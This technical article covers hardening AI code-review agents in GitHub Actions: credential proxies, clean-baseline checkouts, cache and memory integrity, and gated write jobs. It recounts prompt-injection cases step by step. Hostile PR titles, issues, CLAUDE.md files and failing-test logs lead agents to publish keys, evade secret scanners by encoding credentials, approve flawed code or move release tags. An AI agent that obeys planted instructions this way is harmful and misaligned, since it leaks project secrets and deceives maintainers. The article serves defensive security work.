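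Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests, copied the pull request's title into the prompt and gave the agent every environment variable and unrestricted use of its tools. A hostile title was enough to make the agent collect the model key and the job token and publish them in a comment as a "security finding". Google's Gemini CLI Action publicly posted its own model key after reading a hostile issue and the comments under it.

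GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the shell's environment, scanned the agent's commits for secrets and limited its network traffic to approved domains. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment inside an innocent-looking issue, and a maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot for the attack to begin. The agent then ran a shell command, which started with a clean environment but could inspect other processes on the machine. One of them, a tool server, still had four credentials. The command encoded the credentials so that the secret scanner missed them, and the agent pushed them to GitHub in a pull request. The firewall allowed this because GitHub was an approved domain.

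The command ran in the same process namespace as the tool server, and a separate namespace would have hidden the server from it. Anthropic's action now adds this isolation for workflows open to outsiders, on Linux runners where Bubblewrap is available.

The pull-request version of Guan's attack works only if a project using one of these agents has chosen a privileged trigger or otherwise exposed its secrets.

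The vendors treated the reports quite differently:

- **Anthropic** rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the process-listing command that Guan had used and added a warning to the documentation. Guan objects that other commands give the same information, and recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not.
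- **Google** accepted the report and paid $1,337.
- **GitHub** first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the case, paid $500 and described the exposure as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict.

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and paid a bounty the following month, but it did not publish a security advisory or assign a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. A project that relies on automated alerts would probably not have heard about the flaw until Guan published the findings.

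### Why redaction fails against an attacker

Redaction means searching output for secrets and masking them before anyone else can see the output. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this just before a job uploads its files, even if an earlier step failed. The redaction step gathers the secrets the workflow refers to, searches the files for those exact strings, and replaces all but the first three characters of each with asterisks. This helps against accidents, such as a tool printing its whole configuration when it crashes.

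Scanning output for secrets is much weaker against an attacker who can give the model instructions. The planted text in Microsoft's test described the task as a compliance review and asked the model to leave off the beginning of the key. All of Anthropic's keys begin with the same few characters, which GitHub's scanner uses to recognize them. Those characters might also have prompted the model to refuse. The attacker could easily add them back later. Exact matching would have missed the shortened key too, because the complete string never appeared.

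A redactor that also searched for fragments would catch a key with its beginning removed, but not the encoded text from Guan's Copilot test. A language model can also spell a key out in words, reverse it or spread it over several comments, and the attacker can choose a method after studying the redactor. Each new rule also makes the redactor more likely to damage a legitimate review, because source code contains many long strings that look like keys. Redaction is worth keeping for accidental leaks, but a design that depends on it to contain a hijacked agent has already let the agent see the secret.

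### One model request through a proxy

A stronger arrangement keeps the key in a separate program, a credential proxy, which makes authenticated calls for the agent. If the maintainers of the date-parsing library ran their review in GitHub Agentic Workflows with Codex as the agent, a model request would go as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the setup program loads the model key into the proxy's container. The agent's container receives the proxy's address and no key.
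2. The agent builds a prompt from the diff and sends it to the proxy.
3. The proxy attaches the key and forwards the request to OpenAI. The firewall's rules apply to this traffic too.
4. OpenAI checks the key, runs the model and charges the project.
5. The proxy passes the answer back to the agent and records details of the exchange in a log.

Reading every file and environment variable in the agent's container would not reveal the key, because the key was never there.

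OpenAI's *codex-responses-api-proxy* describes the company's own proxy for Codex Action. The proxy accepts only one type of request, to one address on OpenAI's service. It also replaces whatever the agent put in the request's authorization and destination headers. An administrator account starts the proxy and passes it the key as input, so that the agent's less privileged account can't inspect or alter the process.

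### When a commenter chooses the destination

Replacing the destination matters because a program can leak a key by logging in to the wrong server. Qodo Merge, an open-source AI reviewer, let commenters change its settings from a pull request comment, including the address of the GitHub service. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) describes pointing that address at his own server, after which the reviewer sent him its GitHub token. Under the default settings, the token could write to the repository. Ordinary code read the setting and made the call, so the attack did not require fooling the model.

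Amiet published the flaw in August 2024. Qodo later responded with a list of settings that comments could not change. The settings library, Dynaconf, could evaluate expressions inside a value, so Amiet changed the same address indirectly without naming anything on the list. Qodo extended the list, and he got around it again. Qodo eventually turned off expression evaluation, which removed the cause.

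The hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, had a related problem. It read a settings file from the repository under review, and a user could ask it to show its current settings in a comment. It filtered these settings only by name, leaving out any whose name suggested a key, secret or token. Amiet's file got around the filter by copying the server's environment variables into a setting meant for changelog instructions. The comment then showed all the variables, including a key with administrator rights to an Amazon Web Services account.

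Qodo fixed this the day after Amiet reported it in April 2025 but did not replace the key. In September he used another feature of the settings library to run his own code on the production server and obtained the same key, which still had administrator rights. Qodo then replaced the key and disabled the features he had used. The company told him that the key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. When he pointed out that some resources in the account had "prod" in their names, Qodo said they were misnamed.

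Regardless of what the key gave access to, Amiet's code was running on the production server of an app with more than 15,000 installations, each of which had granted write access to at least one repository. The second theft of the key was also avoidable. Fixing a leak does not disable copies of the key that someone already has, and Amiet argues that a company should treat a leaked key as compromised even if the person who found it is friendly.

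### A proxy needs limits of its own

A hijacked agent that can't read the model key can still use it through the proxy. GitHub warns against relying on its API proxy to check which program is calling. Any code inside the agent's container can send the proxy a request, so if the agent runs the contributor's tests there, those tests can call the model at the project's expense.

People may abuse Codex Action without breaking into anything. In *Security*, a guide to the action's risks, OpenAI warns projects that let anyone start it to watch for strangers using it as a free model. Its example is a repository unrelated to cryptocurrency that suddenly receives many issues about mining Bitcoin. By default, only people with write access can start the action.

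A proxy that checks only a request's address doesn't prevent this kind of use. It also needs to cap requests and spending per job, allow only permitted models, and end access when the job ends. If a normal review makes about 30 model calls, a cap of 100 would leave room for a difficult pull request and stop a hostile test that calls the model in a loop.

The proxy should also check which tools each request would use. Some model services offer tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search. If the proxy forwards requests for these tools without checking them, it may open a route to the internet that bypasses the sandbox's firewall.

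Similar limits make sense for the agent's actions. Anthropic's action can optionally cap how many times the agent runs a particular script, so a labeling workflow could allow two label changes per run. The agent might still choose the wrong labels, but it could not relabel the whole project.

### Where GitHub's read-only token is

GitHub writes that from the beginning it wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets". According to its reference documentation, however, the agent's job runs with read-only permissions, and a job with permissions has a token.

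Both statements can be true because the job includes several trusted containers on the same runner as the agent. Agents in this system call outside tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. GitHub's architecture diagram places the GitHub token with the GitHub MCP server, in a separate container from the agent's. A tool gateway in another container starts the MCP servers and has exclusive access to their credentials.

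When the date-parsing agent needs to read an older issue, it sends a request to the gateway. The gateway forwards it to the GitHub MCP server, which calls GitHub with the token and returns the text. The agent can therefore read whatever the token grants access to without having the token.

The type of token still matters. GitHub's diagram shows a personal access token, which may cover several repositories, while a job token covers only one. With a broad token, a hijacked agent could ask the server for text from a private repository and put it in a public comment. The maintainers of a public library should give the server a token that can read that library and nothing else.

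A workflow's author lists the tools that the agent may use through the gateway, and can allow it to search code but not to delete a repository. For public repositories, the gateway also automatically hides issues and comments written by anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. This removes a good deal of hostile text, but it could also hide what an outside contributor has written about the date-parsing change. To review such contributions, the maintainers would have to lower the threshold or have a trusted reviewer approve individual items with a label.

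GitHub's design depends heavily on the gateway, which has access to the runner's Docker service so that it can start the MCP servers. A program that controls Docker can usually take over the whole machine, so a serious flaw in the gateway could expose the model key in the API proxy as well as the gateway's own credentials.

### Three products compared

| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Codex Action | Claude Code Action |
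|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model key is | A proxy in its own container | A proxy process on the same machine | The agent's main process |
| Where the repository token is | The GitHub MCP server's container | Set by the workflow; read-only and unsaved in the current sample | Available to the agent and the commands it runs |
| What separates the key from the agent's tools | A container boundary | Loss of administrator rights | Stripped environments, process isolation and blocked files |
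| When this applies | If the agent supports the proxy | By default on Linux and macOS | Stripping is automatic only when people without write access can start the agent |

In Codex Action, running the proxy as a separate process is not enough by itself to protect the key. The agent and the proxy share a machine, and the default account on a GitHub-hosted runner can gain administrator rights without a password. An agent with those rights could read the key from the proxy's memory, even with read-only file access and no network access. OpenAI says this often surprises developers, who expect that combination of restrictions to be safe.

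The action's default setting therefore removes those rights before the agent starts. On Linux it also cuts off access to Docker and similar services, and it prevents the agent's programs from regaining privileges on the host. GitHub's Windows runners lack a supported sandbox, so the action runs on them only in a mode that OpenAI calls "unsafe". OpenAI also recommends making the agent the last step in its job, because a program the agent started may still be running when the agent finishes, and the agent may have altered files that a later step relies on.

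Claude Code Action has the weakest separation of the three, because the model key is in the same process that reads the contributor's text and runs the file tools. Anthropic uses a stronger design for GitHub access in its hosted service, Claude Code on the web. There, the sandbox gets a limited credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token. Anthropic controls the machines in that service, whereas an action has to run on whatever runner the customer provides. This makes a proxy harder to isolate, although OpenAI's action shows that it is possible.

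### The August 2026 disclosure

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he had stolen secrets from the vendors' own repositories while the agents ran in their default configurations. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow.

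This makes it harder to blame the earlier thefts on careless customers. The vendors know their own agents best, and a small project that copies a vendor's default settings is unlikely to do better than the vendor.

SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* explains that instructions hidden in an issue could cause Claude Code to run code on the runner, which exposed tokens and could allow changes to the repository. In a later flaw, the attacker got data out by encoding it in requests to a Hugging Face repository they controlled. A firewall that allows Hugging Face for ordinary downloads would let such requests through. A credential proxy would at least have kept the model key out of them, because the agent would not have had the key.

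## Building the workspace from trusted files

An AI reviewer can follow a contributor's instructions even when it runs in a strong sandbox with every key behind a proxy. The cause is the checkout step. According to GitHub, this step normally puts the pull request's files in the directory where later commands run. Development tools search that directory for settings and scripts, and generally treat what they find as the project's own.

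### Files that act on the reviewer

Build scripts are the most familiar example. A workflow that tests a project usually calls a script from the repository, so a contributor who edits the script decides what runs. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) describes an automated campaign in which a pull request changed a script in the open-source project Akri, and Akri's workflow then ran the altered script.

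A dependency list has a similar effect, but the code is less visible because the pull request contains only each package's name and version. The installer downloads every package on the list, and many installers also run scripts that the packages supply.

Linter and test settings can load extensions, which is how Amiet got into CodeRabbit. The settings can also do harm without running any code. If one excludes a directory, the reviewer gets a clean linter report even though the linter never checked the files in that directory.

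AI agents may also load tool definitions from the workspace, such as a `.mcp.json` file, which names the MCP servers to start. According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution*, Claude Code Action checked out the contributor's branch, loaded this file from it and enabled every server it listed. A contributor could therefore choose a program for the runner to execute once a maintainer started the review. An automatic trigger could also start it, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.74.

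An agent configuration file contains only text, but *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) traces how three products treat that text as the owner's instructions. Google's Gemini CLI loads `GEMINI.md` as trusted project memory. OpenAI's Codex walks the directory tree and loads `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code Action directs the model to read and follow `CLAUDE.md`. All of this happens before the model sees the change it is supposed to review.

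The program around the model decides which files count as the owner's instructions. Once it has loaded a contributor's file as one of them, the model has no way to tell that the file came from a contributor. Models have become better at refusing instructions in a pull request's description, which they receive as user input, but this doesn't protect against a file loaded as the owner's instructions.

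Isbarov and colleagues demonstrated this with a pull request that added a module to protect web forms against forged requests. The module compared secret tokens in a way that leaked timing information, which can help an attacker guess them. The pull request also added a `CLAUDE.md` that told the reviewer to leave such comparisons to a separate security team. Claude's review called the token handling appropriate and raised only unrelated points. Without the `CLAUDE.md`, Claude flagged the comparison. The attack's success rate varies by model, and a later section gives the figures. The attack used no shell, stolen key or outside connection, so neither a sandbox nor a proxy would have stopped it.

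### The clean baseline

The remedy is to start from files the project has already accepted. For the date-parsing library, the procedure would be:

1. Start a fresh machine or container from an image pinned by its hash.
2. Check out the base branch, without saving the job token.
3. Load the workflow definition, agent instructions, linter and test settings, and tool definitions from that checkout and nowhere else.
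4. Install the packages in the base branch's lock file, which records exact versions, and then close the connection to the package registry.
5. Add the proposed change as a diff or a read-only directory.
6. Run the reviewer and hand its report to the next stage.
7. Destroy the machine and everything on it.

Installing before adding the change means that the installer never runs alongside the contributor's files.

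Image publishers usually label an image with a tag, such as a version number, and they can later move the tag to different contents. A hash is computed from the contents, so a substituted image won't match and the download fails. A workflow can similarly pin third-party actions to a commit hash. The attackers who redirected Trivy's version tags could not have reached a workflow pinned this way. In its guide to Agentic Workflows, GitHub recommends pinning both images and actions, and the system's strict mode enforces this for actions. The sample workflow in Anthropic's *claude-code-security-review* instead refers to the action by its main branch, so each run uses the branch's current contents.

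A matching hash shows that an image is the one the maintainers chose, but that image may already have contained a flaw. Pinning also keeps out fixes, so maintainers need a routine for updating the pins. For example, when GitHub made its checkout step refuse forks' code in privileged workflows, it planned to extend the protection to older versions automatically on July 16, 2026 (a date it later postponed), but maintainers who pin the step to a hash have to upgrade it themselves. On GitHub's hosted runners, maintainers can pin only the container they start, because GitHub maintains the machine's own image.

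Step 5 offers a choice between a diff and a directory. A diff is safer because there are no files for a tool to discover, but it shows only the changed lines and a little context. A directory lets the reviewer open whole files and search them. For privileged workflows, Anthropic recommends the directory, with the base branch at the top of the workspace and the pull request in a subdirectory that the agent may read.

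Some agents also look for instruction files below the top level. Placing the subdirectory outside the workspace and removing known configuration files from it reduce the risk that an agent will load them. The reviewer can still see the configuration files in the diff. A pull request can also contain symbolic links, files that point to other files, so the tool that opens the directory should not follow links out of it. Making the directory read-only prevents changes to it, but a shell can still run scripts stored there.

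### One pull request in two workspaces

Suppose the contributor's pull request now rewrites the date-parsing function, adds a `CLAUDE.md` that says date comparisons need no review, changes a linter setting to load an extension, and adds a small time-zone package to the dependency list. The reviewer can run the linter and the tests.

| File in the pull request | Ordinary checkout of the pull request | Clean baseline |
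|---|---|---|
| Source file | The reviewer reads it, and the tests run it | The reviewer reads it, and nothing runs it |
| Agent configuration file | The agent follows it as the maintainers' instructions | The reviewer sees it as proposed text |
| Linter setting | The linter loads the extension and runs its code | The linter uses the base branch's settings, and the reviewer sees the proposed one |
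| New dependency | The installer downloads the package and may run its scripts | The installer leaves it out, and the reviewer sees its name and version |

With an ordinary checkout, three of the four files take effect before the reviewer comments on them. If the workspace starts from the clean baseline, the reviewer examines all four as part of its review and can tell the maintainer that the contributor wants to exempt date comparisons from review.

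With the clean baseline, the sentence in `CLAUDE.md` no longer reaches the model as an instruction from the owner. The model still reads it and may be influenced by it, so ordinary prompt injection remains possible.

A project could instead delete every agent configuration file from the contributor's checkout. Isbarov and colleagues tested this by removing all Markdown files, but the reviewer can then no longer check changes to the documentation. They also warn that vendors keep adding new kinds of configuration. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test these as attack routes, but a Markdown filter would miss them all. Starting from the base branch avoids the need to list every kind of configuration file, provided the contributor's files stay where the agent doesn't look for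 settings.

In the clean baseline, every file the project has merged counts as trusted. If a maintainer accepts a harmless-looking documentation change that includes a hostile `AGENTS.md`, every later review loads that file as trusted. Projects should require a maintainer's review for agent configuration files, as Robinson recommends for workflow files.

### Running the change in a second sandbox

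A reviewer that only reads the code will miss some problems. The new date function might fail on February 29 or take a minute to reject a malformed string, and neither problem is necessarily obvious from the code. A type checker may also report a missing import because the new time-zone package isn't installed, even though the import would work after the merge.

Legitimate configuration changes go untested too. If a maintainer improves the project's review instructions, the reviewer won't use the new version until someone merges it. One compromise is to load proposed settings when the branch belongs to someone with write access, and to load the base branch's settings for forks. This assumes that maintainers' accounts are secure and that maintainers don't copy outsiders' branches into the repository without checking them.

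The usual way to run changed code is in a second environment, separate from the reviewer's. GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` event provides most of this environment, since it keeps the project's secrets away from a fork's code. A job triggered by that event can install the new package, disconnect from the network, run the changed code and its tests, and return a small results file. The reviewer stays in the clean baseline and reads the results next to the diff.

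The reviewer can also request more tests. For example, it might write a test for February 29, send it to the second sandbox and get back a pass or a failure. The second sandbox doesn't need a model key to run the test.

The output the second sandbox returns matters as much as where the code runs. If it returns its complete log, the contributor is again writing part of the reviewer's input. Isbarov and colleagues tested this on a workflow that sends the log of a failed job to Claude for repair. They added a test whose failure message contained instructions, and in all five runs Claude moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit. These runs came from the repository owner's account. From a fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub happens to leave out a piece of event data that the workflow checks for. The researchers dropped the attack from their results for that reason, but the missing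 data did not make the log safe to read.

A results file should therefore have fixed fields, such as a test's number, whether it passed and how long it took. Fixed fields make failures harder to diagnose, so a project may also want to include a short excerpt of the error, labeled as untrusted. The contributor's code can still falsify a result because it runs alongside the tests. An ordinary reviewer can learn from a failure and treat a pass as weak evidence, but a grader has to rely on the pass, so it needs the stricter separation described in a later section.

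### What vendors load from a pull request

Anthropic and Google have moved toward trusted configuration in 2026, while GitHub has moved its Copilot reviewer the other way.

Claude Code Action now restores certain sensitive files from the base branch before the agent starts. By April 2026 these included `CLAUDE.md`, `.mcp.json`, the `.claude` directory and settings for several other tools. The GitHub user mahangu (2026), in a proposed correction titled *fix*, reported that the action restored these files only at the top level of the repository, so a contributor's version of `CLAUDE.md` in a subdirectory remained in place. *GitInject* reports that the action also loaded a top-level file from a pull request, but it may have tested an earlier version. The researchers say that any of their results may have changed since they notified the vendors.

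Anthropic also publishes a simpler component, `claude-code-base-action`, which doesn't restore anything. Anthropic makes users responsible for supplying a trusted working directory. The sample workflow for Anthropic's separate security-review action checks out the contributor's version.

The same question comes up on a developer's own computer, where Claude Code shows a trust prompt the first time someone opens a folder. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes Anthropic as saying that approving it also covers branches the developer checks out later, and that this is "working as designed". A maintainer who examines a stranger's branch in a trusted folder therefore sees no new prompt. It is safer to examine the branch in a separate, untrusted copy of the repository.

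Gemini CLI used to trust the workspace automatically when it ran without a person present. It loaded configuration and environment variables from whatever the workflow had checked out, according to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, which rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. PolicyLayer's *Gemini CLI* lists version 0.39.1 as the first stable release with the fix and warns that existing workflows may need explicit trust settings. A maintainer whose workflow stops working after the update might declare the folder trusted, which would bring back the original problem if the folder holds a contributor's version of the files.

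GitHub's Copilot code review used to read its instructions from the base branch. In July 2026 GitHub switched it to the head branch, which contains the proposed changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026), the switch lets teams test new instructions before merging them. It covers `AGENTS.md`, Copilot's own instruction files, and agent skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. Copilot also began reading `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` and `REVIEW.md`.

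This removes an inconvenience for teams, but it also lets the author of a pull request supply instructions for its review. GitHub's documentation mentions no exception for forks. Some safeguards remain. MCP servers come from the repository's settings, so a pull request can't add one. A firewall is on by default, except on self-hosted runners, which don't support it. Copilot's reviews don't count as approvals unless someone configures them to. None of these safeguards would stop an instruction to overlook a particular kind of bug.

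| Product | What a pull request can supply | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | Instructions and skills | Tool servers come from repository settings |
| Claude Code Action | `CLAUDE.md` files in subdirectories, as of April 2026 | The action restores listed files from the base branch |
| Claude Code base action | Any setting in the working directory | The workflow's choice of checkout |
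| Gemini CLI, from 0.39.1 | Settings, if the workflow trusts the folder | The workflow has to grant trust explicitly |
| Codex | `AGENTS.md` files, in the workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested | The workflow's choice of checkout |

With any of these products, maintainers of a public software library are safest when they control the checkout directly. Copilot's hosted reviewer doesn't let them do this, so if it reports no problems with a stranger's change, they should treat that as weak evidence that the change is safe.

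### How a cache undoes a clean start

Anything a job saved elsewhere remains after its machine is destroyed. Many workflows keep a cache of files, such as downloaded packages, so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Each cache entry has a key, and a later job that looks up the same key gets the saved files.

In cache poisoning, one job stores altered files that a more privileged job later restores. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, security researcher Adnan Khan (2024) describes finding the problem while building a tool to detect vulnerable workflows. He had been treating workflows that ran a stranger's code as false alarms if they had only a read-only token and no secrets. However, the code could still write to the cache and, through it, reach other workflows.

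Attackers used this route against TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* describes the attack. The attackers forked the project's router library and, early on May 11, pushed three changes in about half an hour. Each change used the privileged trigger to start a workflow that measured the library's size. The job's token was read-only, but that restriction doesn't cover the cache, and a step at the end of the job saved the altered files there. The release workflow used the same setup step and cache key, so it would restore those files just before publishing. A later section covers the unauthorized release of Cline, a coding agent, in which a poisoned cache also played a part.

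GitHub closed the main route the following month. Before then, a workflow started by any event could write to the default branch's cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announces that workflows now get read-only access to that cache if people without write access to the repository can trigger them. If such a workflow's job tries to save a cache, GitHub records a warning and lets the job continue. A maintainer can change a setting to restore write access, but this brings back the risk.

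### Four levels of memory

Agents can also carry notes from one run to the next. GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps these in a folder called cache memory, which it saves in the Actions cache. The read-only rule doesn't fully protect this folder, because an agent that runs on a schedule has a trusted trigger but may still read strangers' issues. A sentence planted in an issue could lead the agent to write a false note, such as that the maintainers have approved the new time-zone package. An agent that prepares releases might then rely on that note.

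GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) gives each run one of four integrity levels. The level comes from the workflow's trust policy, which sets the minimum trust that content must have before the agent may read it.

| Level | Content it covers | Notes the run can read |
|---|---|---|
| `merged` | Changes accepted into the default branch | `merged` |
| `approved` | Pull requests that a reviewer has approved | `approved` and `merged` |
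| `unapproved` | Open pull requests without approval | `unapproved`, `approved` and `merged` |
| `none` | Anything, because the workflow has no such policy | All four levels |

The folder is a Git repository with one branch per level. Before the agent starts, a setup step selects the branch for the run's level and merges in the branches above it. If two versions of a note conflict, the setup step keeps the one from the more trusted level. After the run, another step saves the agent's changes only to the branch for that run's level. The false note about the time-zone package would therefore stay on a low branch, where a release agent at the `merged` level wouldn't see it.

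GitHub describes cache poisoning as a "Bell-LaPadula write-up violation", after a security model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s to protect secrecy. The model ranks people and documents by level. It stops people from reading above their clearance or copying secrets to a lower level, but it lets them write to a higher one. GitHub's rule, which keeps untrusted data out of trusted runs, matches the integrity model that Kenneth Biba published in the same decade, which reverses the two restrictions. The mechanism is sound under either name, but applying Bell and LaPadula's rules literally would permit the flow that GitHub wants to prevent.

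The cache key includes the level and a short hash of the trust policy. GitHub puts the policy's fields (including the blocked users, the minimum level and the permitted repositories) in a standard form, hashes them and keeps the first eight characters. If the maintainers unblock a user or add a repository, the hash changes and the next run looks for a different cache. Notes gathered under one policy therefore don't carry over to another, even the useful ones.

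The rules are less strict during migration from older caches. The specification's last fallback key is `memory-`, which matches an entry from any level or policy. GitHub keeps it only for migration and plans to remove it. The setup step also imports files from the older, unsorted format into `merged`, the most trusted of the four branches, although GitHub acknowledges that nobody can tell where those files came from. A project that has let agents read public issues should delete its old caches before upgrading.

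The levels also don't separate outside contributors from one another. Two contributors with unapproved pull requests share the same notes, so the first can still influence the review of the second's pull request. For the date-parsing library, the simplest solution is to give the reviewer of outside pull requests no memory.

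## Turning a reviewer's output into comments and changes

A contributor may still influence what an AI reviewer writes, even if the reviewer runs in a strong sandbox, holds no keys and takes its settings only from trusted files. People and programs then act on that text. A misled reviewer could flood the date-parsing library with pointless comments or post malicious links under the project's own account. If the maintainers let it propose fixes, it could alter a file unrelated to the change under review, such as the release script. It could also write text that a later workflow step pastes into a command and executes.

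In GitHub Agentic Workflows, safe outputs delay every write until the agent has finished. GitHub's compiler splits the maintainers' workflow into separate jobs. For each job, it defines which programs run, what permissions they have, which files the job passes on, and which later jobs may use them.

### From a request to a posted comment

The maintainers choose which kinds of write the agent may request, such as commenting or opening a pull request, and how many of each per run. GitHub's defaults allow one comment, one new issue and one new pull request, but up to ten comments on individual lines of code. If the workflow file has no section on safe outputs, the compiler adds permission to create one issue, so leaving the section out does not stop the reviewer from opening an issue.

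A comment on the date-parsing change goes through these steps:

1. The agent reads the pull request in a job with read-only permissions. To request a comment, it calls a tool named `add_comment`.
2. A small server in another container checks the form of the request and appends it to a file. Each line of the file is one JSON object (a set of named fields), such as `{"type":"add_comment","body":"The new parser rejects February 29."}`.
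3. After the agent exits, the job uploads the file as an artifact.
4. A threat detection job examines the requests, along with any code changes the agent proposes, and can stop them from going further.
5. A separate job with write permission downloads the file, checks the requests and posts the comment.

The safe output processor, which carries out step 5, follows a fixed order. It checks each request against the schema for its type, which lists the permitted fields and what they may contain. It then counts the requests of each type, cleans the text, and removes links to domains that the maintainers haven't allowed. If a request names another repository, the processor checks the repository against a separate allowlist. It also fills in references to items that the same run is creating, such as a comment that mentions a new issue. The processor sends a request to GitHub's servers only after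 all of these checks.

A comment may have at most 65,536 characters, 10 mentions of other users and 50 links. The server in step 2 checks these limits as soon as the agent makes the request, and returns an error that explains the problem so the agent can shorten the comment and try again. The processor repeats the check in case someone has tampered with the file. It also drops any field that the schema doesn't define, and measures the size of a code change itself instead of accepting the agent's figure.

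The file may also be empty, in which case the job in step 5 succeeds without doing anything. A contributor who gets the reviewer to write nothing therefore ends up with a successful run and no review. An agent can mark the run as failed by reporting that a broken tool prevented the review, but this relies on the agent to make the report. A project that depends on its reviewer should check that a review appeared.

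### What text cleaning covers

Cleaning mostly targets text that has an effect when GitHub displays it or another program reads it. The processor removes invisible characters and HTML comments, which makes it harder for a hijacked reviewer to pass hidden instructions to the next agent that reads the thread. It disables slash commands at the start of a comment, because some projects have bots that run them. It also disables mentions of users not on an approved list, so the agent can't notify them. Links can use only ordinary web and email addresses.

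The processor doesn't restrict which sites a comment may link to unless the maintainers supply an allowlist of domains. As with a firewall, an entry for `github.com` also allows links to an attacker's repository there. The processor also leaves code blocks unchanged, since editing them would corrupt the code under discussion. A misled reviewer could therefore put harmful installation instructions in a code block, and a reader might copy them.

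### Four requirements for separating the jobs

GitHub states the separation as four requirements, AR1 to AR4, in words and in set notation. In the simplified versions below, P(x) is the set of permissions job x has, and W is the set of permissions that allow writing to GitHub. The symbol ∩ gives the elements two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set.

**AR1** keeps write permissions away from the agent:

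P(agent) ∩ W = ∅

The agent has no write permissions, so even an attacker who fully controls it cannot use it to post a comment or change a branch directly.

**AR2** controls how requests reach the job that carries them out. For every request r:

channel(r) = artifact storage

This rules out environment variables, network connections and shared file systems. Over a live connection, a hijacked agent could probe the privileged write job and adapt to its responses. An artifact is a finished file that the write job opens after the agent has stopped. GitHub also prefers artifacts because they leave a record, make tampering evident and have access controls.

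**AR3** limits each job that performs writes. For every such job j:

P(j) = the smallest set of permissions that j's operations require

This rules out a single job with permission for every kind of write. A job that only creates issues, for example, can't push code. But GitHub's permissions are fairly coarse, and permission to comment on an issue also allows closing it or rewriting its description. The processor's code therefore has to limit a commenting job to comments, and a flaw in that code could expose the token's other permissions.

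**AR4** is about the credentials that a program can reach, which may differ from the permissions that its job declares. If C(x, t) is the set of credentials within reach of x at time t, then at every moment while the agent runs:

C(agent, t) ∩ (credentials of the write jobs) = ∅

An agent's job can declare read-only permissions, which satisfies AR1, and still violate AR4 because an earlier step left a write token in a settings file. AR4 also requires credentials for outside services, such as the issue tracker Linear, to stay in the step that uses them. GitHub can check AR1 automatically from the compiled workflow, but checking AR4 requires a manual audit of every route by which a credential could leak, so a violation is more likely to go unnoticed.

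### Five comments where three are allowed

Suppose the date-parsing change is pull request 212. The maintainers allow three comments per run and links only to `github.com` and `python.org`. The agent asks to post five comments. Three describe ordinary findings, one links to a site that isn't on the list, and one is addressed to issue 88.

All five requests match the schema, but the limit is three, so the processor rejects all of them, including the three ordinary findings, before checking the link or the destination. No comment appears, and the run's log records the count, the limit and a summary of each rejected request. The library's logs are public, so even a rejected request may expose some of its text.

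If the agent had requested only three comments (one finding, the one with the link and the one for issue 88), the result would depend on the maintainers' setting for destinations:

| Request | Five requests | Three requests, default setting | Three requests, agent may choose the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finding | Rejected | Posted on 212 | Posted on 212, if the agent names it |
| Forbidden link | Rejected | Posted on 212, with a notice in place of the link | The same, if the agent names 212 |
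| Aimed at issue 88 | Rejected | Posted on 212 | Posted on issue 88 |

By default, the processor takes the destination from the event that started the workflow and ignores any number that the agent supplies. It also ignores the agent's number if the maintainers have set a fixed one. This protects issue 88, but the comment meant for it ends up in an unrelated discussion. The agent can choose a destination only if the maintainers use the wildcard setting, `"*"`.

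GitHub rejects the whole batch because partly carrying it out could leave a project in an inconsistent state. That makes sense for linked issues, but review comments are mostly independent, so a contributor can suppress genuine findings by getting the agent to make one request over the limit. Maintainers can reduce this risk by telling the reviewer to put all its findings in a single comment, although a hijacked agent may not comply.

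The limit also applies to each run separately, so someone who opens 40 pull requests could get up to 120 comments from a reviewer with a limit of three. The specification is still a working draft, and it contradicts itself on how to forbid comments altogether. It treats a limit of zero as invalid in one passage and as a way to turn off a type of output in another.

### When the output is a code change

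Some reviewers also propose fixes. The processor opens an agent's pull requests as drafts by default. It can check the changed files against a list of protected files and a list of files the agent may edit. If the maintainers let the agent add commits to an existing pull request, each patch is limited to 10 kilobytes by default. The processor won't push to an outside contributor's fork, so on the date-parsing change, the agent would have to describe its fix in a comment or open its own pull request.

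Code changes also complicate the separation between the agent and the token. GitHub's diagram of the system shows the server that records requests as having no access to GitHub's API, but its list of threats describes that server as holding the GitHub token and running Git commands in a workspace that the agent can edit. A hijacked agent could create a directory there with misleading Git settings, causing the server to use the wrong repository or run a program named in the settings.

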